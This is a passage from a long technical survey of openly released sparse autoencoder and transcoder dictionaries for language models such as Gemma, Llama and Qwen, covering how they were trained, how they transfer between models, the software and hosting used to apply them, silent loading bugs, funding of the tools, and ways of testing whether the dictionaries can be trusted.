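The team trained each dictionary on 4 billion to 16 billion tokens. It reports that, for a dictionary of 131,000 features, one training step on 4,096 activations took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about a day, not counting the work of producing the activations. A researcher who needs only one dictionary may need far fewer tokens. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a dictionary for Qwen3-8B trained on 5 million tokens preserved 98.4% of the model's predictive performance by a standard measure, compared with 98.9% for one trained on 500 million. According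 to the paper, similar performance does not guarantee similar features.

Researchers can regenerate activations, but this is expensive at Gemma Scope's scale. The team used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3. It stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, with roughly 100 tebibytes for a single site in one layer of the 9B model. Storing them for 10 to 100 days was at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, and it let the team retrain dictionaries with different settings.

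Finally, researchers choose whether to train dictionaries on a base model, which only continues text, or on the chat version that developers make by training it further. Gemma Scope mostly used base models, but it also included dictionaries for three layers of the 9B chat model.

### What Gemma Scope 2 was meant to repair

Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of Gemma 3 in five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and chat versions. According to its announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind widened the coverage because some behaviour appears only in large models and because researchers need chat models to study refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training). The team stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope, and trained over a trillion parameters.

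The release also includes many more transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in a model but not how the model computed them. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output using sparse features, so researchers can use it in place of the MLP. If they also hold the attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one transcoder feature on another in a later layer is linear. They can then trace a chain of features from the prompt to the answer.

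Gemma Scope had transcoders for only one model, and they harmed its predictions more than ordinary dictionaries of MLP outputs did. Its team could not rule out errors in its own implementation. The new release offers skip transcoders, which add a direct linear path:

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec + W_skip x.

W_skip captures the linear part of an MLP's computation, so the features don't need to represent it. McDougall and colleagues found that adding W_skip improved reconstruction at the same sparsity.

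Dictionaries trained on separate layers may each contain a copy of the same feature, or only part of a feature spread over several layers. Gemma Scope 2 addresses this with two kinds of multi-layer dictionary. A crosscoder gives each feature a direction in several layers, and the released ones cover four layers of each model. A cross-layer transcoder does the same for the outputs of all the MLPs. The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team trained these only for the two smallest models. The team saved computing time by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones and skipping features that closely matched those already chosen.

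Matryoshka training addresses a problem within each dictionary called absorption. Suppose one feature represents words that begin with *s* and another represents the word *snake*. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active than when two are, so the *snake* feature may also come to encode the first letter, and the general feature may not activate on *snake*. Anyone who relied on the general feature to find words beginning with *s* would miss some of them, with no obvious pattern.

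Matryoshka training, named after Russian nesting dolls, arranges the features in nested groups. Each group includes the one before it, up to the whole dictionary, and has to reconstruct the activation on its own. If the *snake* feature is outside the first group, the general feature has to stay active on that word. In its announcement, Google DeepMind credits the technique with resolving certain flaws in the first release, but the technical paper lists whether it helps with splitting as an open question.

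The first release had a cluster of features that were active on a large share of tokens. Such features tend to be harder to interpret, so the team added a penalty for them and could eliminate all features active on more than 10% of tokens. The team also replaced the fixed penalty per active feature with one that grows with the squared distance between the number of active features and a target, which makes it easier to produce a dictionary of a chosen sparsity.

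Squared error doesn't account for how much each mistake affects the model's next prediction. The team therefore gave a few dictionaries a short extra round of training that also compares the model's predictions with and without the reconstruction. Karvonen (2025) had found in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* that doing this for the last 25 million tokens of training cut the damage to predictions by 20% to 50%.

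The chat dictionaries in the first release were trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. For Gemma Scope 2, the team collected real user prompts, generated answers with the Gemma models and continued training the base dictionaries on the results. Because each chat dictionary starts from a base one, researchers can compare the two feature by feature.

Such a large release needs careful labels. Google's *Gemma Scope 2*, the download page for the 4B chat model's dictionaries, recommends 64,000 or 256,000 features and medium sparsity for most purposes. An example on the page describes one of its folders as trained on the 270M base model, which looks like text copied from another page. The mistake is fairly harmless because the two models' activations have different lengths, so the wrong combination would cause an error.

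### Other open dictionaries

Llama Scope, from Fudan University and two research institutes in Shanghai, contains 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the model's 32 layers has dictionaries for three sites and a transcoder, all at two widths. The team trained them with TopK, then converted them to JumpReLU by finding a threshold that keeps the same number of features active on average. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, shows a later set from Fudan on its page *DeepSeek-R1-Dist-Llama-8B* (2025). That set is for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

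OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2, a much older and smaller model than GPT-4. They are awkward to use because the user first has to subtract each activation's average, rescale the result and subtract the decoder's bias, as described in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). The Gemma Scope and Llama Scope teams also rescaled activations during training, but by one constant, which they then built into the released weights. OpenAI's rescaling can't be built in this way because it differs for every token.

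Incompatibility has already prevented some reuse of released dictionaries. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained their own dictionaries for GPT-2 because OpenAI's did not fit their method easily. For Pythia, a family of small research models, they used ready-made dictionaries from the nonprofit EleutherAI. EleutherAI also publishes sparsify, its program for training dictionaries. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used sparsify with default settings to train dictionaries for two Qwen3 models.

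The company Goodfire has released dictionaries for much larger models, but for few layers. *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* covers two chat models, and *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two dictionaries for the full DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Before releasing the Llama dictionaries, Goodfire removed features it considered harmful, many of them related to graphic descriptions of crimes, so anyone using these dictionaries to study harmful behaviour should expect gaps. Goodfire reports that the removed features, together with features that never became active, made up about 30% of the 8B dictionary and 3.5% of the 70B one.

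In 2026 most of the new releases were for Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models. The Qwen Team released 544 dictionaries, covering every layer of seven models at two settings each. All were trained on the residual stream, and only one of the seven models is a chat model. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026), also largely from Alibaba, trained dictionaries on the attention and MLP outputs of Qwen3 chat models as well as the residual stream. In June they promised to release the weights in the coming months. On attention outputs, their dictionaries of 65,000 features preserved the model's predictions less reliably than those of 16,000, and they suspect that feature splitting and absorption are the cause.

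*REINS-SAE*, a collection of dictionaries from an EMNLP 2026 paper, includes a set for Qwen3.5-2B, a model the Qwen Team had already released dictionaries for. The two sets number their features separately, so a finding about a feature in one does not automatically apply to the other.

| Release | Models | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2B to 27B | Three sites in every layer of 2B and 9B, and three layers of 27B |
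| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | Three sites and a transcoder in every layer |
| Goodfire (2025) | Llama 3.3 70B | One layer |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | Three sites and a transcoder in every layer, plus multi-layer versions |
| Qwen-Scope (2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | Residual stream in every layer |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026, weights promised) | Qwen3 chat models, 1.7B to 8B | Three sites in every layer of 1.7B and 4B, and the residual stream in early layers of 8B |

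### When a new model replaces the old one

The Allen Institute's 2016 mouse data still describe the visual system of a species that people study. Language models go out of date much faster, and fewer people care about a finding on Gemma 2 once they have moved to Gemma 3, even though it remains true of Gemma 2.

A Qwen3 model sometimes mixed Chinese into its answers to English prompts. The Qwen Team ranked the active features by strength, found one for Chinese text, number 6159, and stopped the mixing by suppressing it. In a dictionary for a new model, feature 6159 will probably mean something unrelated. Researchers can reuse the training code and the procedure, but they have to train the new dictionary, write the descriptions, find the feature for Chinese again and work out how strongly to suppress it.

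Volunteers and small teams may fill the gap with less thorough work. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* offers dictionaries for all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model. Each was trained on 110 million tokens of programming text, while those in Gemma Scope were trained on at least 4 billion tokens of general text. The Qwen Team had already released dictionaries for the 27B model of the Qwen3.5 series, which has the same number of layers and activation vectors of the same length. Those dictionaries would therefore run on the newer model without an error, whether or not their features still meant the same thing.

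### Moving dictionaries to other models

Dictionaries trained on a base model usually also work on its chat version. When Lieberum and colleagues applied base-model dictionaries to answers from the Gemma 2 9B chat model, the dictionaries harmed its predictions only slightly more than ones trained on the chat model did. The gap in unexplained variance was larger. The team suggests that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features and adds a few new ones that have little effect on the next token. Researchers studying chat behaviour may be looking for those new features.

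In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), a Gemma Scope dictionary raised the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 0.863 in the 2B base model and 0.886 in the chat model. The dictionary transferred well between the two, though it made predictions considerably worse in both. Transfer failed for the first generation of Gemma's 2B model, where chat training had changed the weights by an unusual amount.

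Pruning, which sets many of a model's weights to zero so that it takes less computation to run, has a similar effect. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested official Gemma Scope dictionaries on pruned models. For Gemma 3 1B, removing half the weights by a method that accounts for how much each weight is used raised the unexplained variance from 0.011 to 0.024. Removing the smallest half instead raised it to 0.077 and cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. For Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest half doubled the unexplained variance, from 0.267 to 0.533.

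Moving a dictionary to a model of a different size takes an extra step, because the activations have different lengths. Chen and colleagues learned one linear map from the larger model's activations to the smaller model's and another map back. They combined these maps with the smaller model's dictionary to make a dictionary for the larger one. Dictionaries moved from Gemma 2 2B to 9B left 21% to 42% of the variance unexplained, much more than training on the 9B model directly did. One reason is that a moved dictionary can use only 2,304 of the larger model's 3,584 dimensions.

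The moved dictionary was more useful as a starting point for training. For two small Pythia models, it cut the computation needed to reach about 90% explained variance by 30% to 50%. That figure counts the computation used to learn the maps but not to produce the activations. All the pairs came from the same family of models, so the result is only weak evidence about moving a dictionary from Gemma to Qwen.

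Researchers can also reuse the tool that writes the descriptions. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a feature from its direction. The tool worked on a second dictionary for the same model without further training. With an adapter, a version built on a 27B model described a 1B model's features better than the 1B model's own version did, but the 27B version gave no such improvement for a 4B model.

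*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trains a single dictionary for four models by mapping their activations into a common space. On the same input, any two of these models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. OLMo, a fifth model added later, matched the others equally well.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead give each model its own encoder and decoder but use one numbering for the features, so feature 500 should mean the same thing in every model, though its direction differs. They trained on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. The models split text into tokens differently, so the team lines up stretches of text that end at the same point. Each model's encoder then scores every feature, and the 128 features with the highest combined scores become active in all four models.

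Each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations even when the feature strengths come from the other models, which encourages features to correspond across models. Half of the training steps select features using only one model, so that users later need to run only the model they are studying. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate dictionaries.

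To add a new model, the team keeps the feature list fixed and trains only a new encoder and decoder. POYO, the model of monkeys' brain activity, can take in a new recording in much the same way. For a newer Qwen model with a different internal design, the new encoder and decoder explained 97% as much variance as the model's own separate dictionary. For the chat version of the Llama model, they explained slightly more than its separate dictionary did. Whoever adds a model still has to run the original ones during training, because the features selected for them serve as the reference.

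Automatic descriptions were clear for only 10.6% of the cases tested with the shared dictionary, although separate dictionaries did no better, at 4% to 10%. Descriptions that were clear in one model mostly held in the others. But the same feature did not always affect the models' outputs in the same way, and scores for this influence had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. A researcher could therefore reuse a description to find a feature in a new model, but would need to test again what suppressing the feature does.

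Ognev and colleagues tested only small models and English training text. They took their main results from a point about 85% of the way through each model, and the same method gave different results at mid-depth when one model's feature strengths were used to reconstruct another's activations. A shared list may also leave out features that only one model has learned. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this by giving each model some private features alongside the shared ones, but the private features would still need new descriptions for every model.

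## Common code and hosting for examining language models

To use a released dictionary, a researcher also needs software that can run the model and read and change its activations partway through. Most researchers get this from a few free libraries and from Neuronpedia, the website for browsing features.

### One feature from start to finish

SAELens' *Usage Guide* has example code for most of the work needed to find which feature in Gemma 2 2B is strongest at the end of "The capital of France is", and to see how the model's answer changes without that feature. The code uses a Gemma Scope dictionary of 16,384 features.

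| Step | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load the model | TransformerLens or nnsight | A model whose internal steps are open to inspection |
| Read the activations after layer 12 | TransformerLens or nnsight | 2,304 numbers for each token |
| Pass them through the dictionary | SAELens | 16,384 strengths for each token, nearly all zero |
| Look up the strongest feature | Neuronpedia | A description and example passages |
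| Change the feature and finish the run | SAELens, with TransformerLens or nnsight | The model's new prediction |

The dictionary identifies the strongest feature only by a number, so the researcher has to look it up. For example, Neuronpedia describes feature 2026 of a layer 5 dictionary for this model as "sequences of tabs". The feature's page also lists the language model that wrote the description, the dictionary file and the number of text samples the page is based on (36,864).

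The obvious way to remove a feature is to set its strength to zero, decode the result and put it back into the model. But a dictionary never rebuilds an activation perfectly, so this also removes whatever the dictionary had missed. In the small example from the previous section, the dictionary rebuilt the activation (4, 1) as (4, 0), an error of (0, 1). Removing feature A and decoding gives (0, 0), which has lost the error as well as the feature. SAELens has an option that adds the error back, which gives (0, 1). With this option on, changing feature *i* from strength fᵢ to fᵢ′ turns the activation *x* into

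x′ = x + (fᵢ′ − fᵢ)dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's direction. Nothing else in the activation changes. The guide's nnsight example leaves the error out, so anyone who copies it should compare the result with an unaltered reconstruction as well as with the original model.

### TransformerLens and uniform names

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, also publishes Transformers, the library that most people use to run them. The library's code follows each model family's own conventions. Dumas (2025) points out in *nnterp* that GPT-2's layers are under `transformer.h` and Llama's are under `model.layers`. So an experiment written for one model may fail on the other.

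TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda created in 2022, originally rewrote every supported model in one common form so that researchers could run the same experiment on any of them. This form has hooks, which are named points where a user's own function can read or replace the numbers inside the model. But someone had to rewrite each new architecture by hand, and any difference between the copy and the original could cause errors.

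Version 3.0 of TransformerLens dropped the rewriting and instead runs Hugging Face's own code, using an adapter for each architecture to attach the common names (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). This raised its coverage from about two dozen model families to 48 architectures and 9,000 models, though volunteers have checked only some of these from end to end. According to the current TransformerLens README, the library covers more than 50 architecture families. Installing NeuronScope, a small command-line program built on the library, also installs TransformerLens 3.6.0.

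### nnsight and experiments on remote machines

The nnsight library, from Northeastern University, worked with models' original code from the start. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it separates an experiment from the model. The researcher writes ordinary Python inside a marked block. nnsight records the operations as a graph rather than running each line immediately, and it also records where the graph reads from the model and writes back to it. The only restriction is that the combined graph of experiment and model can't contain a loop, so an experiment can use layer 5's activations to change layer 20 but not the reverse in the same run.

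Because the graph is data, nnsight can send it to another computer. Adding `remote=True` to the code sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a free service that keeps large models loaded so that users don't have to wait. Several people's experiments can share one copy of a model, and each person gets back only the values they asked to save, which avoids sending huge numbers of activations over the internet.

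Few laboratories could run the largest models themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues note that a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory. They also surveyed 184 interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. They suggest that engineering obstacles explain part of this, although many researchers probably choose small models because they are simpler to study. NDIF's capacity is also limited, since it lists its hardware as 32 graphics processors, and it can't host models whose developers keep the weights private.

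Hugging Face models use inconsistent names for the same parts, and researchers who use nnsight alone have to deal with them. Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer over nnsight that standardizes these names. It covers more than 50 model variants. When it loads a model, it checks that the activations have the expected shapes and that changing them affects the output.

### SAELens and Neuronpedia

SAELens, now in version 6, trains dictionaries and loads ones that others have trained. It has a registry of known releases, so a user can download a dictionary by giving the names of the release and the dictionary within it. It can also load any dictionary on Hugging Face that was trained with SAELens. Users with dictionaries in other formats are asked to write a loader and consider contributing it. TransformerLens briefly had its own dictionary code, but in *TransformerLens 2.0* Meyer announced its removal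 and directed users to SAELens.

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2. It included a game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that about half of the 10,000 descriptions scored better than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Neuronpedia dropped the game and began hosting dictionaries for researchers. It published its code and over 4 terabytes of data in March 2025, so others could keep a copy running if the site closed.

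At that time Neuronpedia covered 11 models. It now lists about 40, holds more than five terabytes of data, and lets visitors search 50 million features and other directions. Without installing anything, visitors can also enter their own text to see which features respond, or change a feature and read the model's new output. Other programs can use these functions too.

### The circuit-tracing library

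Looking up one feature doesn't show how the model uses it. In May 2025, participants in Anthropic's Fellows programme released circuit-tracer, a library for finding chains of features that lead to an answer. They made it with Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) presents the library as an open version of a method from its own research.

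The *circuit-tracer* library runs a prompt with a transcoder in place of each MLP and adds an error node for whatever a transcoder fails to predict. It then calculates the direct effect of every active feature, error node and input token on later features and on the model's most likely next tokens. The resulting attribution graph is usually far too large to read, so the library prunes it. By default, according to its PyPI page, it keeps the nodes that account for 80% of the total influence and the links that account for 98%. The user can then set a feature to a different value and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

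Version 0.5.0, from April 2026, works with transcoders for Gemma 2 and 3, Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. It can run on either TransformerLens or nnsight. The nnsight option supports more models but is slower and still experimental.

### What plays the part of NWB

Interpretability has no exact counterpart to NWB. Hugging Face provides common storage, and SAELens comes closest to a common format for dictionaries. A SAELens dictionary has a weights file and a configuration file, which can record the model, the hook name, the length of text used in training and sometimes the hook's equivalent name in Hugging Face's code.

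There is no agreed name for a place in a model. All the names below refer to the activations after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B (counting from zero):

| Software | Name |
|---|---|
| TransformerLens 2 | `blocks.12.hook_resid_post` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.12.hook_out` |
| nnsight | `model.layers[12].output[0]` |
| nnterp | `layers_output[12]` |
| Hugging Face's list of hidden states | `hidden_states[13]` |
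| sparsify | `layers.12` |

Neuronpedia also has its own identifiers for whole dictionaries. Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* gives the example GPT2-SMALL@9-RES-JB, which stands for GPT-2 Small, layer 9, residual stream, by Joseph Bloom. The identifier is convenient for looking up a feature, but it doesn't include the exact hook or any rescaling.

Even within one release, the naming conventions can be unclear. McDougall and colleagues' download page for the 4B chat model's dictionaries uses a release name ending in `resid_post`, while SAELens' guide uses one ending in `res`. Entering the wrong name should at least stop the program.

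The makers of a dictionary often explain the remaining details in ordinary text. Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, a careful example, specifies the layer (in two notations), the training text, the removal of padding and whether each dictionary expects raw or normalised activations. A person can follow this text, but a program that loads the dictionary can't use it to check the user's activations. NWB's validator has a similar weakness.

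### Mismatches that cause no error

A SAELens dictionary accepts any activation of the right length, so it returns a list of features even if the activation comes from the wrong place or has the wrong scale.

*Scaling and centring.* By default, the older way of loading a model in TransformerLens alters the weights to make some analyses easier. For GPT-2, one alteration subtracts the average from each residual-stream activation. This leaves the model's output unchanged, because GPT-2 subtracts the average before using the activation, but it can change which features a dictionary detects. The table uses the dictionary from the previous section, with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.6, 0.8) and thresholds of 1.5.

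| | Activation | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 6) | 2 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Centred | (−2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2.8 |

The strongest feature changes from B to C. (Real activations have hundreds or thousands of numbers, so centring usually changes them less.) SAELens' guide warns users to load models without this processing, because most dictionaries were trained on raw activations. TransformerLens 3 turns the processing off by default, which the project calls the biggest change in the library's behaviour. A dictionary trained on processed activations now receives raw ones unless the user turns the processing back on.

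A wrong scaling factor does similar damage. Halving an activation pushes weaker features below their thresholds. A TopK dictionary would still return its usual number of features, so counting them wouldn't reveal the mistake. According to the SAELens release notes, contributors had to correct both a scaling factor and a layer index while adding one family of dictionaries. They also added a test that compares the results with those of the original code. Another fix, listed in the September release notes (SAELens, 2025), corrected the conversion of the library's own older TopK dictionaries.

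*Layer position.* Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the input to the first layer, so the output of layer 12 is entry 13. Someone who asks for entry 12 gets the output of layer 11, which has the same length and is often similar enough to produce plausible features. The OLMo page warns about this, but it treats entry 32 as the direct output of layer 31, the last layer. Hugging Face's code commonly normalises the final entry, so the two may well differ.

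Version 4.54 of Transformers caused a subtler problem by changing what Qwen and Llama layers return. These layers used to return several items, with the activations first, so many programs read item 0. After the update, the layers returned the activations directly, and item 0 became the activations for the first text in the batch. Dumas reports that this caused silent bugs in many experiments, and that nnterp's loading checks caught the change on the first day.

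Models usually put a start marker before the text, and its activations can be very different from those of other tokens. Suppose a dictionary has 60 active features on each of nine ordinary tokens and 1,500 on the start marker. The average over all ten is 204, which is far from the count on any of them. One of the examples in SAELens' guide leaves the first token out of this average, but users have to know to do the same in their own code.

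Every prompt for a Gemma 3 chat model begins with the same four tokens, and the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders were not trained on them. At first, circuit-tracer discarded the transcoders' errors only at the first of these positions. According to its release notes, version 0.3.1 (January 2026) fixed this by discarding the errors at all four. Since version 0.4.0, the library has raised an error when a prompt for these models lacks the standard opening.

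Version 0.3.1 also fixed how the library calculated error for skip transcoders, which combine sparse features with a direct linear path. The library had left out the linear path. If an MLP's output is 10, the features predict 3 and the linear path predicts 6, the true error is 1, but the library would have recorded 7. The affected graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 made the transcoders look worse than they were.

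Comparing two independent programs can expose such bugs. In August 2026 Neuronpedia released interp-engine, a system for running models and reading 34 standard points inside them. Lin (2026), in *Introducing: interp-engine*, reports that comparing the system's outputs with those of other libraries on more than 50 models revealed several wrong results in the other libraries. Dictionary makers could offer a simpler safeguard by publishing a sentence with its expected feature strengths. Users whose numbers didn't match would know something was wrong before drawing conclusions.

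### Adoption through tools

Formats in interpretability have mostly spread by coming with tools that people want, as one of NWB's eLife reviewers recommended. No funder or archive requires researchers to use SAELens' format, but a dictionary in that format is easy for others to load, and one on Neuronpedia gets a public page for every feature. Google DeepMind (2025) used Neuronpedia for the interactive demonstration of Gemma Scope 2, and the site also hosts dictionaries from Alibaba, Goodfire and Fudan University.

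This approach also changes who does the conversion. Each neuroscience laboratory converts its own recordings to NWB, but a tool's maintainer can write one loader that lets every user of the tool open a whole release of dictionaries. Dictionaries are easier to convert because each is a few arrays of numbers, while a recording session may include video, voltages and a mouse's behaviour.

The disadvantage is that each tool can have its own requirements. Michael Hanna, one of circuit-tracer's main developers, uploaded a second copy of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders with the configuration files the library needs. The conventions can also change with the software. TransformerLens 3 still accepts the old hook names, but Larson lists removing them as a possibility for version 4. By contrast, new data types for NWB go through public review.

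The 34 points in interp-engine are perhaps the nearest thing to a proposed standard. They have the same names in every supported model, and the documentation has diagrams showing where each one is. Lin also reports that interp-engine has more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on one large model, which may attract people who don't care about standard names. But one organisation designed the list for its own software, and other developers have no obligation to follow it.

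### What later work has built on these tools

Circuit-tracer is the clearest case of one group building on another's released dictionaries. Its Gemma 2 graphs could use transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained for Gemma Scope, and its Gemma 3 graphs use those from Gemma Scope 2. This meets the working criterion for accumulation because the graphs take the transcoders as input, and training new ones would have cost much more than reusing them. The case is stronger for Gemma 3 because its transcoders cover models of up to 27 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, circuit-tracer also offers cross-layer transcoders from another source, so the original Gemma Scope release was helpful but replaceable.

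The study of pruned models in the previous section also passes, since it tested how well official Gemma Scope dictionaries still worked after the models were changed. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) put more than 200 dictionaries on Neuronpedia for comparison. Many were their own, so this is better evidence for shared hosting than for reuse of released dictionaries.

The software builds on earlier libraries. Nnsight runs Hugging Face's models, and nnterp runs on nnsight. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) report in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* that Neuronpedia used both libraries to serve several models. By August, Neuronpedia had moved its production work to interp-engine. The earlier libraries had still saved its developers months of work, and the developers checked the new system against outputs from other libraries.

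Usage figures are incomplete. In a comment on the funding site Manifund, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali counted more than 500 public code repositories that rely on TransformerLens, including some from Meta, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. NDIF's home page lists more than 850 GitHub stars for nnsight. Neither figure measures how many findings depended on the software, and a repository may contain only a student's exercise. Nobody appears to have found and classified the papers that used Gemma Scope or TransformerLens, as de Vries and colleagues did for the Allen surveys, so it is much easier to show that these tools support other tools than to count the discoveries they made possible.

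### Who maintains the tools and who pays

| Project | Version | Main maintainers | Known support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 3.6.0 | Jonah Larson | Donors on Manifund, for work on version 3 |
| nnsight and NDIF | nnsight 0.6.1 (February 2026) | Northeastern University | US National Science Foundation |
| SAELens | 6 | David Chanin and Decode Research | Donations to Decode Research |
| Neuronpedia | Updated continuously | Johnny Lin and Decode Research | Open Philanthropy, the Long Term Future Fund, Anthropic and others |
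| circuit-tracer | 0.5.0 (April 2026) | Michael Hanna and Decode Research | Began in Anthropic's Fellows programme |

TransformerLens has little funding for such widely used software. On Manifund, the project sought $10,000 to pay Bryce Meyer, then the maintainer, for two months, and $3,000 for a contributor Meyer was mentoring. The full goal of $30,000 would have covered Meyer's work for the rest of 2025. Neel Nanda, who no longer ran the project, paid for the two months. By comparison, the main NWB grant provided more than $1 million a year.

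Meyer later had to step back, and Larson, a former colleague, took over in February 2026. The handover went fairly smoothly because Larson had been contributing since the previous autumn and Meyer was available to help finish version 3. It might have been harder if Meyer had left suddenly. Larson is now developing a tool that uses Claude to draft adapters for new architectures, which could reduce the work one person has to do.

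NDIF has more institutional backing. NDIF's *The Fabric* describes it as a partnership between Northeastern and the supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. As a remote service, NDIF has running costs that a library doesn't. If the money for TransformerLens ran out, people could keep using the last version for a while, but experiments on NDIF would stop once its machines were shut down.

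Circuit-tracer officially joined Decode Research in February 2026, so Decode now has a part in three of the five projects. This makes it easier to keep them compatible, but a funding problem at Decode could affect all three. Outside help is growing, at least for SAELens, which Neuronpedia said in July had received a surge of contributions. However, it isn't always clear who is responsible for a project's code. The circuit-tracer package on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, comes from a repository owned by a user called Caerii, while the official code is in Decode's repository.

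## Testing whether a released dictionary can be trusted

If a user's feature strengths match a published example, the dictionary is running correctly, but its features may still have little to do with how the model works. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers have to test dictionaries indirectly.

### Why close reconstruction is not enough

Developers usually compare dictionaries by how closely they rebuild activations with a given number of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which this comparison favours the wrong dictionary. Suppose a model represents a coloured shape by adding one of three colour directions to one of three shape directions. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, rebuilds a blue square perfectly with two active features.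 A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one. If every active feature adds λ to the training loss, the losses are 2λ and λ. Training therefore favours the nine combinations, although the model represents the three colours and three shapes separately.

Karvonen and colleagues describe an extreme case of the problem, in which a dictionary of unlimited size has one feature for every possible activation. It would reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active feature, but it would explain nothing.

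Another common measure looks at the model's predictions. If *H* is the model's normal prediction loss, *H\** is the loss with reconstructed activations and *H₀* is the loss with the activations set to zero, then

loss recovered = (H₀ − H\*) / (H₀ − H).

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.3 when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the activations, and 12 when the activations are deleted. The dictionary recovers 9.7/10, or 97%, of the loss added by deletion, even though using it raises the model's loss by 15%. The score is high mainly because deleting the activations raises the loss so much.

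### Planting features in artificial data

One alternative is to build artificial activations from known features and check whether a dictionary finds those features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by summing about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of dictionary, giving each the correct number of features and sparsity target.

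They compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs (JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the true features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a similarity above 0.8 to any learned direction. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9% of the true features.

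In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training puts little pressure on the dictionary to learn it. A released dictionary may therefore lack the features needed to find traces of rare behaviour.

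These tests resemble the fully simulated recordings for spike sorters more than hybrid recordings, because nothing in them comes from a real model. The results depend a lot on how the data are made. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used artificial data in which some features can occur only when a broader one does, and the average similarity between the learned directions and their matched true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make the task harder, but TopK's success in the simple version suggests that better training could fix part of the problem.

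### SAEBench and an audit of its measures

Real models have no planted features, so most evaluations use tasks with a measurable result. SAEBench, which Karvonen and colleagues published in its full form in 2025, combines eight measures:

| Measure | What the test does |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Replaces activations with their reconstructions and measures the damage to predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Has a language model describe a feature, then predict from the description which passages activate it |
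| Sparse probing | Tries to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession, from one or a few features |
| Absorption | Looks for general features that fail because a more specific feature has taken over |
| Unlearning | Suppresses features to remove knowledge of biology and checks that other knowledge survives |
| RAVEL | Tries to change one fact about a city, such as its country, without changing others, such as its language |
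| Spurious correlation removal | Deletes features for a misleading clue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Deletes features for one category and checks that classifiers for other categories still work |

The team trained more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features, for one layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M. It also tested dictionaries from Gemma Scope.

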